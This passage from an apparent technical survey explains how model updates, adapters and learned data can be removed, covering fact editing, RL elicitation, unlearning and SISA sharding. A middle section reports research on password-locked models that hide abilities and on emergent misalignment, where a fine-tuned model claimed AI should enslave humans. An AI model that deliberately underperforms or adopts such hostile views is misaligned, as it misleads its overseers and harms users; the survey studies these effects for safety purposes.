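Methods that correct individual facts often use a lookup instead of a trained router. In *MELO* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), each batch of corrections gets its own slice of a LoRA adapter. Each correction also gets a key, made up of the activations the model computes for the corrected question. Nearby keys form a cluster that has a radius and is centred on their average. If a new question falls inside the nearest cluster, the model applies the slice for the closest key in that cluster; otherwise, the base model answers alone.

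MELO's clusters change as edits arrive. Suppose keys are single numbers and every cluster starts with a radius of 1. Edit 1 has key 0, so its cluster covers −1 to 1. Edit 2 has key 2 and the same target answer, so MELO widens the radius to 2 and moves the centre to 1. The cluster now covers −1 to 3. If an operator deletes edit 2's key but leaves the cluster unchanged, a question with key 2.5 still falls inside it. The closest remaining key belongs to edit 1, so the model applies edit 1 to a question that the base model would have answered if edit 2 had never been made.

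In MELO, adding an edit can also delete earlier ones. If the new edit falls just outside a cluster with a different target answer, MELO shrinks that cluster and drops any edits that no longer fit. Removing the new edit later doesn't restore them.

*Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA*, which introduced SoLA, reports how often MELO picked a different adapter slice from the one it had assigned during editing. With more updates to the cluster centres, these mismatches increased and accuracy fell. However, the researchers varied the number of updates by changing the cluster radius, which could itself cause mismatches.

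SoLA avoids moving centres by giving each edit its own key and adapter and freezing both after training. It compares a question with the keys at the first edited layer, before any adapter has acted, so one edit can't shift another edit's key. If the nearest key is less than 0.01 away, the model uses that key's adapter. Deleting a key therefore leaves the other keys and adapters as they would have been without that edit.

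The design is convincing, but the rollback test covers only five questions from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, and the researchers call it illustrative. They deleted the keys for four questions, and all four answers reverted. For example, the base model placed the star Nu Cancri in the constellation Hydra, the edited model correctly answered Cancer, and after the deletion the answer was Hydra again. The fifth edit, whose key they kept, still worked. The zsRE experiments used T5-small, a 2019 model with about 60 million weights. The researchers also tried SoLA on models with 7 and 8 billion weights, but report no rollback test for them.

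I expect a larger test on the edited questions to succeed too, because the model runs on its original weights when no key matches. The matching threshold is a bigger concern. At 0.01, a key will rarely match another edit's question, but it may also miss rewordings of its own. A plot in the paper shows that rewordings are close to the original questions, but not whether they are within 0.01. With a looser threshold, a question whose key is gone could match a neighbouring key and get that edit's answer instead of the base model's, though this would still meet the never-happened standard.

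*MLUBench* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2026) trains adapters that make a model refuse questions about particular people, films or companies, and uses a separate commercial model as the router. The router names the subject of each question, and the system checks that name against a list for each adapter. If it finds no match, the original model answers. An operator can withdraw an adapter by deleting its list, without retraining the router, because the router was never trained on the adapters. However, every question needs a second large model, and the routing may change if the provider updates that model.

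### Running means that outlast an adapter

Batch normalization, a type of layer common in image models, can keep a trace of an adapter even in a system without a router. It subtracts the mean from each activation and divides by the standard deviation. During training it takes both from the current batch of examples. In use there may be only one input, so the layer relies on running averages that it stored during training. After each training batch, it updates the stored mean:

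new mean = 0.9 × old mean + 0.1 × batch mean

The factor 0.1 is called the momentum. Suppose the stored mean is 0 and an adapter in an earlier layer shifts the activations so that each batch has a mean of 5. After ten batches, the stored mean is 5 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) = 3.26. Freezing the base weights doesn't prevent this, because the layer updates its averages with this formula rather than by gradient descent. Engineers have to switch these updates off separately.

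Detaching the adapter returns the average activation to 0, but the normalization layer still subtracts its stored average of 3.26. With a standard deviation of 1, an activation of 2 becomes −1.26 instead of staying at 2, and a ReLU unit after it outputs 0. A checksum detects the problem only if it covers the stored averages as well as the weights.

The safest repair is to restore the averages from a saved copy. Without one, engineers can run data through the network with the adapter off, the weights frozen and the averages free to update. If the batches have a mean of 0, the stored mean falls from 3.26 to 1.14 after ten batches and to 0.02 after fifty. Engineers routinely do something similar after averaging the weights of several image models, because none of the stored averages fit the combined model. Recomputing the averages is also a common way to adapt an image model to a new kind of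 picture, and it can improve accuracy without changing any weights. After a rollback, though, the recomputed averages will differ from the old ones if the pictures differ from those in the original training set, so this repairs the model's behaviour without necessarily restoring its stored state.

Most language models avoid this problem because they use layer normalization or a simpler variant called RMSNorm, which compute their statistics only from each token's own activations. RMSNorm divides the activations by their root mean square. For the activations (3, 4), the root mean square is 3.54, so the result is (0.85, 1.13) regardless of what the model processed before. Both methods usually then multiply each number by a learned gain, a weight that all the adapters share. If engineers trained the gains together with an adapter, they have to restore the original gains when they remove the adapter.

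## Updates that bring out abilities the base model already has

Even after an operator restores the weights, the router and the stored averages exactly, the model may still sometimes behave as it did with the update. Suppose that before anyone trained the refund adapter, the shop's base model already told one customer in ten that opened software could be returned. The adapter made this answer common, and detaching it returns the rate to one in ten. A customer who asks ten times then has a 65% chance of getting this answer at least once.

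An update can elicit an ability that the base model already has or add one that it lacked. Detaching an update that only elicited an ability leaves that ability in the base model, where other prompts, repeated sampling or a little training may still bring it out. This doesn't violate the never-happened standard, since the base model would have had the ability without the update. But it matters to operators who detach an update to remove the ability.

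### Pass@k

Testers can measure how far out of reach an ability is by letting the model try a problem several times. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model that solves a problem on 2% of tries has about a 28% chance of solving it within 16 tries, about 73% within 64, and 99.4% within 256. An update that raises that rate to 50% per try is very useful, but after the update is detached, anyone who can make 64 tries and recognise a correct answer will probably still get one.

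On a benchmark, testers average pass@k over all the problems, and an update can raise this average for small k while lowering it for large k. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts. Training raises the success rate to 60% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. Average pass@1 rises from 2% to 30%, but average pass@256 falls from 99.4% to 50%.

Pass@k can understate or overstate a model's abilities. A model that succeeds on average once in 10,000 tries has a 90% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row, so a long run of failures doesn't prove that an ability is absent. With a large k, lucky guesses can also count as successes. The answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has about a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 tries.

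### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Developers use reinforcement learning (RL) to make language models better at mathematics and programming, and researchers disagree about whether it adds abilities or mostly elicits them. In the usual version, the model writes a group of answers to each problem and a program checks them. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

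Some RL methods score each answer relative to the others sampled for the same problem. If two of eight answers are right, the right ones get +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every answer gets zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model therefore learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from. This is a reason to expect RL to bring out abilities the base model already has, because it needs some correct answers to reinforce.

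The best-known evidence for elicitation comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions trained by RL. The trained versions did better when given one try per problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when given tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, Minerva, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 points with 128 tries. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems the base model had solved. For five of the six problems they could judge, at least one correct answer rested on sound reasoning.

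If RL mainly makes probable answers more probable, sampling differently from the base model should have a similar effect. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this by raising the probability of each complete answer to a power. If three possible answers have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, raising these to the fourth power and rescaling them gives 0.61, 0.19 and 0.19. Doing this to each word's probability separately can instead favor the less probable answers. If those two answers begin with the same word, that word has a probability of 0.6, which rises to 0.84 after the same calculation.

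There are too many possible answers to list, so Karan and Du's program generates one, repeatedly rewrites it from random points onwards, and accepts or rejects each rewrite based on the probability the model assigns to it. This method requires no training, yet it nearly matched RL on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and beat RL on a programming test.

The method did much worse on harder problems. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied it to Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024 in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, it scored 9.6%, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling and 23.1% for the RL version. But their results for repeated tries agree with those of Yue and colleagues. The table gives the share of 120 AIME problems solved.

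| Tries | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

Guessing may make the base model look more capable here than it is. It gave 9.4 different final answers per 16 tries, compared with 8.0 for the RL version, so it had more chances to be right by accident.

Zhang and colleagues also had the base model generate text, but substituted the RL model's token wherever the two models preferred different next tokens, which was at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain in single-try accuracy. RL therefore needs to change few token choices to get most of that gain, though the experiment doesn't show that the base model could make those choices alone, because the RL model had to run alongside it.

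A simpler change, which didn't need the RL model, was to force the base model to start its answers with "Alright", as the RL version nearly always did. This recovered 35% of the gain. Other habits of the RL version didn't transfer so easily. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule cut accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. Engineers who learn about the useful opening by watching the trained model can still put that word in a prompt after they detach the update, and so keep about a third of the gain.

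Other researchers have looked for reasoning in the base model's activations using steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to the activations to push a model towards some behaviour. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) built a hybrid in which the base model generates the text and a detector taken from a reasoning model controls when each vector is applied. They argue that if the hybrid performs as well as the reasoning model, training mainly taught the model when to use abilities it already had. However, they fitted the vectors to predict the reasoning model's next tokens, so the vectors may add some of the ability they are supposed to reveal in the base model.

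*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a case between eliciting an existing ability and adding a new one. The researchers used a base model's activations to derive a vector for backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. Adding the vector made the reasoning model backtrack but not the base model, so the base model apparently had the representation without the behaviour.

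### Evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that long enough RL training lets a model solve problems that the base model fails however often it tries. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied RL to a 1-billion-weight model that had seen only 4 billion tokens. Its single-try accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 2% to 18%, and its pass@32, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 tries, also rose. Pass@32 fell only when they fine-tuned the model on written solutions before RL, so they attribute the drop to the fine-tuning. That explanation fits poorly with the mathematics tests of Yue and colleagues, who applied RL directly to base models and still found a drop, though with more tries per problem.

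Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, make a stronger case that RL can add abilities, because they knew everything their first model had trained on. They taught a small model rules for shortening strings of symbols one step at a time, then set problems whose step-by-step solutions exceeded its 256-token limit, so it had to combine several steps into one. Before RL, the model solved none of 32 problems on the two hardest levels in 1,024 tries each, but after RL it solved some within 16 tries.

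They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify logic circuits. At four levels of difficulty, the RL version solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems within 16 tries, and every solution used at least one valid combined step. The starting model rarely solved any within 1,024 tries. However, it solved 39 of 40 problems whose step-by-step solutions fit within the length limit, so it might solve many of the others with a higher limit. If so, detaching the RL update would remove the combined steps but leave a slower way to reach the same answers.

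Much of the disagreement may come from differences in what the base models could do before RL. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small models two operations on strings of five digits. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. All three models learned each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 problems that combined them, even with 64 tries per problem.

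RL then had no effect on two of the models. When Qu first gave them 100 examples of combined operations, RL helped, raising one from 6% to 45%. The third model, Gemma-3-1B, went from zero to 48% without such examples. Qu later found that Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries, and that RL had built on those rare successes. A tester who saw only Gemma's score of zero on the 150 problems would have concluded that it lacked the ability.

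If successes are too rare, worked solutions from a stronger model can supply them. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues gave their models 20 such solutions to problems near or beyond the limit of what the models could solve, then continued with RL. Averaged over five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while RL alone lowered it by 0.5 points. Yue and colleagues also found that training on a stronger model's solutions could extend what a model could solve.

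Evidence up to late 2026 suggests that ordinary RL on a capable base model mostly makes it more reliable at solving problems it could already sometimes solve. Detaching such an update should therefore reduce the model's reliability more than it reduces the range of problems the model can solve given enough attempts. Detaching an update that was trained on a teacher's solutions, or that taught the model new combinations of steps, may remove more of its abilities.

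### Hidden abilities and unwanted behaviour

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied hidden abilities under controlled conditions by training strong models to imitate weaker ones unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, a model looked weak in ordinary tests, but fine-tuning it on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore its full performance. This could even restore abilities locked with a different password. A few examples can't teach a whole skill, so the skill must already have been in the weights. However, these locks were created by fine-tuning, and abilities that are hidden for other reasons may be harder to bring out.

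Updates can also bring out behaviour that nobody intended to train. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws without mentioning them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The training data contained no opinions about AI and humans, so the model must have drawn on what it had learned earlier.

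*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) later found a likely source of the misalignment in the base model. The study searched the activations of the base model underlying GPT-4o for recurring directions. One direction responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters and was more active in the misaligned models. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced them.

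Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, extracted a similar direction from one fine-tuned model. Removing that direction also reduced misalignment in models with other adapters trained on other data.

Detaching one of these adapters stops it from pushing the model along this direction, but the direction remains in the model, and another adapter can use it. If the shop replaces one adapter trained on flawed data with another such adapter, the same behaviour could return even though the two share no weights. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (Zou, 2026) describes a milder example, in which reasoning traces reappeared after merging. Text generated by a misaligned model can also pass that model's traits on to other models.

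### New facts, and how to tell the difference

An adapter can also contain information the base model never had. Suppose the shop trains one on its eight-digit account number with a supplier. The base model can only guess the number, with a 1 in 100 million chance per try, or about 1 in 390,000 over 256 tries. Detaching the adapter therefore removes the number from the model. The same should be true of the invented facts that O'Neill and colleagues stored in separate adapters.

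Detaching an update can also remove a whole subject if the base model hasn't seen it. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained an 800-million-weight model on general text, code and scientific papers. They then trained separate LoRA adapters on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Turning the adapters off leaves exactly the model that never trained on those subjects.

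The result depends on keeping each subject out of the base model's training data. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the data, the unlabelled texts on these subjects went into the base model. Even after the subjects were removed, the model predicted texts on them as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training (a compute ratio of 0.85).

An operator who doesn't know whether the base model has an ability can sample many answers, try other prompts or briefly fine-tune the model on that ability. Fine-tuning often reveals abilities that the other tests miss, but it can also teach them from scratch. To tell the difference, the operator needs to fine-tune a control model that never had the ability. If the base model learns the ability from much less data than the control, it probably still had most of that ability before fine-tuning.

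Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, made this comparison for biology, using models with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. They first tested RMU, which tries to erase a subject from a trained model by disrupting its activations on texts about that subject. The treated model regained its old performance after 13 million tokens of biology text. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without medicine, chemistry and earth science as well needed 92 million. RMU evidently hid much of the knowledge instead of removing it.

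Training a control model from scratch takes a lot of compute, and the test's result also depends on how much fine-tuning the tester allows. Roland and colleagues used about half a million tokens and warn that using many more would give some of the ability even to a model that had never trained on the subject.

Tests of separate skills can also fail to detect an ability the model has. Some of Qu's models had seen G only in combination with F. They scored between 0% and 1% when asked to apply G alone, yet they used it correctly within some complete solutions. RL then raised their accuracy on combined problems to between 17% and 40%.

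### Directing what a model learns into removable parts

Detaching an adapter can't remove an ability that the base model learned during pretraining. Developers can instead try to keep the ability in a removable part of the model from the start. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes masking gradients during training so that chosen examples update only a chosen part of the network. Deleting that part should then remove most of what those examples taught.

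Shilov and colleagues' version reserves one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer for biology. Biology articles can update only these reserved parts. The researchers switch off the reserved parts for a tenth of the other articles, so that the model learns to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. The model then needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, as many as the model trained with the strictest filter. Matching an ordinary model's general performance took about 5% more computation.

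This approach can also handle missing labels, which a data filter can't. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, similar texts tend to update it even when they are unlabelled. In a smaller experiment with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 1 million Spanish tokens.

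Roland and colleagues' method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for every restricted subject. After a single training run, any combination of these modules can be switched on or off, while filtering the training data requires a separate run for each combination. In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, switching the modules off gave results close to those of filtering. With half the labels missing, the compute ratio for removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA adapters.

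However, GRAM doesn't keep the subjects entirely separate. In the 800-million-weight experiment, each batch of text on a restricted subject also had a 50% chance of updating the shared weights. Switching off the module leaves those changes in place, so the design doesn't guarantee the close match with filtering seen in the experiment.

Both methods have to be in place when pretraining begins. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead try to move knowledge out of mixture-of-experts models that have already been pretrained. They add new experts to each layer and train them on texts about a hazardous subject, while training the original experts only on general text. They then delete the new experts and use a light version of RMU to clean up the hazardous knowledge that remains.

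On WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological hazards where guessing scores 25%, the model Qwen3.5 scored 83.2% originally and 32.4% after deletion and cleanup. Adding the deleted experts back raised the score to 80.8%, so they contained most of the knowledge. The results for another model, Intern-S2, show how much each step contributed.

| Stage | WMDP-Bio score |
|---|---|
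| Original model | 83.4% |
| After training the new experts | 79.4% |
| After deleting them | 64.3% |
| After the RMU cleanup | 29.6% |

Deleting the experts lowered the model's score by 15 points, and the cleanup lowered it by another 35. Most of the reduction therefore came from the cleanup, the kind of erasure that Shilov and colleagues found easy to reverse.

Jin and colleagues report that their removal survives later training much better than RMU alone. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen3.5 scored 42.8% with their method and 78.3% with RMU. But the comparison favors their method, because they put the new experts back before the fine-tuning, so that those experts could absorb any hazardous knowledge, and deleted them again afterwards. A developer who controls the whole process can do this, but someone who downloads the released model doesn't have those experts, so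 the 42.8% doesn't measure how easily that person could restore the knowledge.

Shilov and colleagues expect that even after a clean removal, users could still supply the missing information in a prompt, as they can with models trained on filtered data. Roland and colleagues write that clean separation may be impossible when a restricted ability overlaps with one the developer wants to keep. The shop would face this problem with its refund answers, because telling a customer that opened software can be returned takes almost the same knowledge as telling them that it can't.

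## Sharded training and exact unlearning as a template

Engineers who expect to remove part of what a model learns can organise its training around that removal. Most research on this concerns deleting personal data. Exact unlearning means removing data so that the resulting model has the same distribution as one trained without that data. This applies the never-happened standard only to the model, not to logs, memories or people who have seen the outputs.

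The definition compares distributions because training is partly random. Two runs on the same data usually end with different weights, so there is no single correct model to match. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) therefore requires each possible model to be as likely after training on a record and then unlearning it as after training without it.

Exact unlearning must produce each possible model with the same probability as retraining without the deleted data. Suppose that without a customer's record, training ends with a weight of 0.9 or 1.1, each half the time. A method that returned 0.9 if the customer had asked for a refund and 1.1 otherwise would always give a model that retraining could have produced, but the weight would still reveal whether the customer asked for a refund. Nobody can detect this by inspecting one finished model, so the evidence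 for exact unlearning has to come from the training procedure.

### How SISA works

Retraining from scratch meets the definition but is expensive. Bourtoule and colleagues' method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), reduces the amount of retraining:

1. Engineers divide the training data into shards, with each example in exactly one shard.
2. They train a separate model, called a constituent, on each shard. No gradients or weights pass between constituents.
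3. Within each shard, they add the data in slices. They train on slice 1 and save a checkpoint, continue on slices 1 and 2 and save another, and so on.
4. To answer a question, they run every constituent and take a majority vote.
5. To delete an example, they take it out of its shard, load the last checkpoint from before its slice, and repeat the training from there.

Suppose a company has 60,000 examples and would normally train one model on them for 12 passes, processing 720,000 examples. With 20 shards, each constituent model trains on 3,000 examples. Bourtoule and colleagues adjust the number of passes so that slicing doesn't change the total training time. If a shard would need e′ passes without slicing, it gets 2Re′/(R + 1) passes with R slices. With e′ = 12 and five slices, that is 20 passes, or four per stage. The amount of retraining needed to delete an example then depends on which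 slice it is in.

| Slice with the example | Stages to repeat | Examples processed | Speed-up over full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 5 | 36,000 | 20 |
| 2 | 2 to 5 | 33,600 | 21 |
| 3 | 3 to 5 | 28,800 | 25 |
| 4 | 4 and 5 | 21,600 | 33 |
| 5 | 5 | 12,000 | 60 |

The average is 26,400 examples, a speed-up of 27. For a shard of D examples, the general formula is

average cost = e′D × (2/3 + 1/(3R))

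On average, deletion takes at least two-thirds as long as retraining the whole shard, however many slices there are, so slicing makes it at most 1.5 times faster. Bourtoule and colleagues give a best-case speed-up of (R + 1)S/2 for S shards, which is 60 here, but it applies only when the example is in the last slice.

The savings shrink when many requests arrive together, because they fall in different shards. For K requests handled as a batch, with N examples in total and no slicing, the expected number of examples in the affected shards is

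N × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K

Ten requests affect shards holding about 40% of the remaining data, and 60 affect shards holding about 95%. This agrees with Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that SISA stops saving time at about three requests per shard.

In their experiments, 20 shards with 50 slices each made retraining 4.63 times faster for 8 requests on shopping records, and 2.45 times faster for 18 requests on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. Sharding alone would give speed-ups of about 3.0 and 1.7 by the batch formula, so slicing presumably accounts for most of the rest.

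The method did much worse on ImageNet, which has 1,000 image classes. For 39 unlearning requests, the speed-up was only 1.36x. Top-five accuracy, the share of images whose true label is among the model's top five guesses, fell by 19 points because each constituent model saw too few examples of each class. Starting from a model already trained on public data reduced this problem considerably. On a different image dataset, with 10 shards and a pretrained base model, top-five accuracy fell by under 1 point and ordinary accuracy by about 4 points.

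### One shard for each update

SISA can be applied to updates by treating each update's training data as one shard. Engineers train every update on the same frozen base with no other update attached, and combine the results by a rule they fix in advance. Removing an entire update then takes less work than deleting a single record, because they can discard the update without retraining anything. The remaining updates are exactly what they would have been if the removed one had never been trained.

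In the online shop, this would have prevented the German adapter from depending on the refund adapter, and the router from being tuned with the refund adapter among its choices. Bourtoule and colleagues considered a controller that would learn which constituent model to use for each input. They decided against it because the gain in accuracy was modest and a deletion request might force them to retrain the controller as well.

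Slices correspond to updates that engineers train on top of one another. If the shop had saved a checkpoint before each update, it could return to the one from before the refund adapter and repeat the later training. This would let the shop restart from a model the adapter hadn't affected, though the result would still depend on the order of the updates.

Voting is harder to carry over. SISA's shards are random samples of data for the same task, so every constituent model can attempt every question, but the shop's updates cover different things. If only one adapter in twenty has learned the refund rules, the other nineteen can outvote it. The shop would need a fixed rule for choosing adapters, such as selecting by the customer's language, or router rows that engineers train separately, as in FlexOlmo.

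Isolation also prevents one update from building on what another has learned. A German adapter trained alongside the refund adapter can rely on it for the refund rules, while an isolated one has to learn everything it needs from its own examples. If it has few examples, it will probably perform worse, as the ImageNet constituents did.

Running all the constituents for each answer is expensive too. Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearnable Algorithms for In-context Learning*, compare methods by the number of questions per deletion request at which a method costs as much as retraining one ordinary model:

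(U_method − U_ordinary) / (I_ordinary − I_method)

Suppose a single model takes 1 unit of compute to answer a question and 1,000,000 to retrain. With 20 shards, a deletion requires retraining only one shard's model, which takes 50,000 units, but each answer takes 20 units because all 20 models must run. The two approaches use equal compute at (1,000,000 − 50,000)/(20 − 1) = 50,000 questions per deletion. If customers ask more than that between deletions, keeping one model and retraining it each time takes less compute. At 2,000 questions a day, they would reach that number in 25 days.

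Muresanu and colleagues propose putting a few examples in the prompt instead of training on them, so that deletion doesn't change any weights. The choice of examples can still depend on a deleted one, for example if a program groups all the data and picks one example from each group. Their method, ERASE, rounds the centres of these groups so that deleting one example rarely moves them. But longer prompts increase the computation needed for each answer. On one task, with two examples in the prompt, ERASE used less computation than fine-tuning only when there were fewer than about 5,200 questions per deletion.

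### Switching off layers

Adapters reduce several of these overheads because all the constituents can share one base model. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) presents S3T, in which engineers train the adapter weights in different layers on different slices. They train the last layer on slice 1, freeze it, train the second-to-last layer on slices 1 and 2, and continue downwards. To delete an example from slice 3, the operator switches off the third layer trained and every layer trained after it. The first two can stay on because they were not trained on slice 3.

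A deletion from slice 1 would switch off everything, so S3T also trains copies with the slices in other orders. With four slices, the orders might be 1-2-3-4, 4-1-2-3, 3-4-1-2 and 2-3-4-1. After a deletion from slice 1, the fourth copy still has working layers for slices 2, 3 and 4. After a second deletion, this time from slice 2, the best remaining copy is the third, which still has working layers for slices 3 and 4. Training more copies than there are slices doesn't increase the expected number of deletions before a full retraining, though it can leave a better model running until then.

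Training this way barely reduced language models' performance. After instruction tuning, Llama2-13B scored 51.6% on MMLU with S3T and 51.8% with ordinary adapters. The deletion tests used image classifiers. On one image dataset, SISA took 2.8 times as long as S3T to handle 1,000 deletion requests.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues call this exact unlearning because no active layer has trained on the deleted example. But it doesn't generally meet the same-distribution definition, because if the example had never existed, the rest of slice 3 would still have been there and all the layers would be running. The difference matters even more for updates, because removing one from the middle of the sequence also switches off every later update in that copy.

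### Combining adapters for each question

In *Exact and Efficient Unlearning for Large Language Model-based Recommendation*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduce adapter partition and aggregation (APA), which avoids running the language model once per shard. They divided 1,024 training examples into four shards by grouping texts with similar meanings, then trained one adapter on each shard. For each new question, APA finds similar examples in a separate validation set and gives more weight to the adapters that did well on them. It then combines the adapters using these weights, so the model runs only once.

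The table gives AUC, the probability that the system ranks an item a user liked above one the user disliked. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Books | Films |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter trained on all the data | 0.674 | 0.743 |
| SISA with four adapters | 0.673 | 0.704 |
| APA | 0.683 | 0.726 |

Retraining one shard of the film data was 3.96 times faster than retraining on all of it, and combining the adapters added about 0.02 seconds per question. Accuracy on books held up with shards of 256 examples but clearly fell with shards of 128.

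*Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (Kuo, Setlur and colleagues, 2025) points out that APA's unlearning may not be exact, because its grouping depends on the data and removing one example could move others to different shards. To match a system that never had the example, the operator would have to repeat the grouping and possibly retrain every adapter. A random split would avoid this, but when Hu and colleagues tried one, the score on books fell from 0.683 to 0.650, below that of a single adapter. The problem doesn't arise if each shard is one update's data, because the engineers then choose the shards without looking for similar texts.

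### Merging and subtracting thousands of models

Kuo and colleagues fine-tune a separate model for each user, add the weight changes together, and throw the separate models away. To remove a user, they train that user's model again and subtract its changes from the sum. Retraining requires the original data and a training run that reproduces the weights exactly, which in practice means using the same software and hardware. The subtraction is also subject to rounding error, as with any merged update.

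With merging, deleting the first of 500 users requires training on one user's data, while a single shared model would need retraining on the other 499. Removing all 500 users one at a time takes 499 single-user training runs with merging and about 125,000 with the shared model, roughly 250 times as many.

Plain merging loses accuracy when there are many models. A common remedy is to give each user a mask, a list of which merged changes to apply. Earlier methods chose the masks by comparing each user's model with the merged one, so deleting one user changed everyone else's masks. Kuo and colleagues' method, SIFT-Masks, instead draws a random sign for every weight before training and lets users change that weight only in that direction. With signs (+, −, +), a user whose training would otherwise give changes of (+0.2, +0.1, +0.3) ends up with roughly (+0.2, 0, +0.3) and a mask of (1, 0, 1).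 The mask depends only on that user's data and the random signs, so it stays valid when another user leaves.

In their largest test, they trained adapters for 2,500 Reddit users to predict which forum a comment came from.

| Method | Accuracy | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Separate adapter for each user | 86% | 95 GB |
| SIFT-Masks | 82% | 3 GB |
| One adapter trained on everyone's data | 74% | 38 MB |
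| Plain merge | 59% | 38 MB |

Someone with three adapters has no reason to use this method, because keeping three files is easier and more accurate. The method also requires knowing which user's mask to apply, so it suits personal adapters better than a public assistant that anyone can ask about anything.

### Whether this is practical for large language models

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in their survey *Unlearning in LLMs*, call methods like SISA "rarely practical for modern LLMs" because they need special training pipelines and much more storage. Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues (2025), in *DP2Unlearning*, add that these methods require running a separate model for every shard. They also argue that complete removal goes further than European data protection law requires, since that law doesn't apply to anonymised data.

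They instead train the base model with differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the result. After a deletion request, they fine-tune that model on the remaining data, which takes about half the computation of retraining from scratch. This isn't exact unlearning, because the deleted example may still have a small influence. Bourtoule and colleagues rejected differential privacy for that reason, because exact unlearning would require setting the limit to zero, which would stop the model from learning anything.

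These objections seem to rule out sharded pretraining. Each of twenty large base models would have only a twentieth of the data, and users would pay to run all twenty. Sharding suits adapters much better, because they need little storage or compute to train and don't have to learn language from scratch. But the language models in the S3T experiments had at most 13 billion weights, and those in the SIFT-Masks experiments had at most 1.5 billion, far fewer than the largest models companies run today. An operator can adopt the main rule, training each update on the bare base, without any of these systems.

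### What the shared base already contains

All the adapter methods rely on a base model that was never trained on the data someone may want to remove. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues explicitly assume that deletion requests concern only the fine-tuning data. The guarantee also weakens if people choose what to delete after seeing the model's outputs.

Suppose some of the support conversations used to train the refund adapter had also appeared on a public forum, and the base model had trained on that forum. Discarding the adapter wouldn't remove their influence on the base, so exact removal would mean retraining the base without those posts and then retraining every adapter on top of it. A company that uses another company's model can't retrain the base. Copies in two different shards cause a similar but smaller problem, because engineers have to find and remove both.

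### Comparing the models before and after

Even a perfect removal can expose information about the deleted data to an attacker who has access to the model from before and after the removal. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) showed that comparing the two versions' outputs can reveal whether a particular record was deleted, often more reliably than examining the original model alone.

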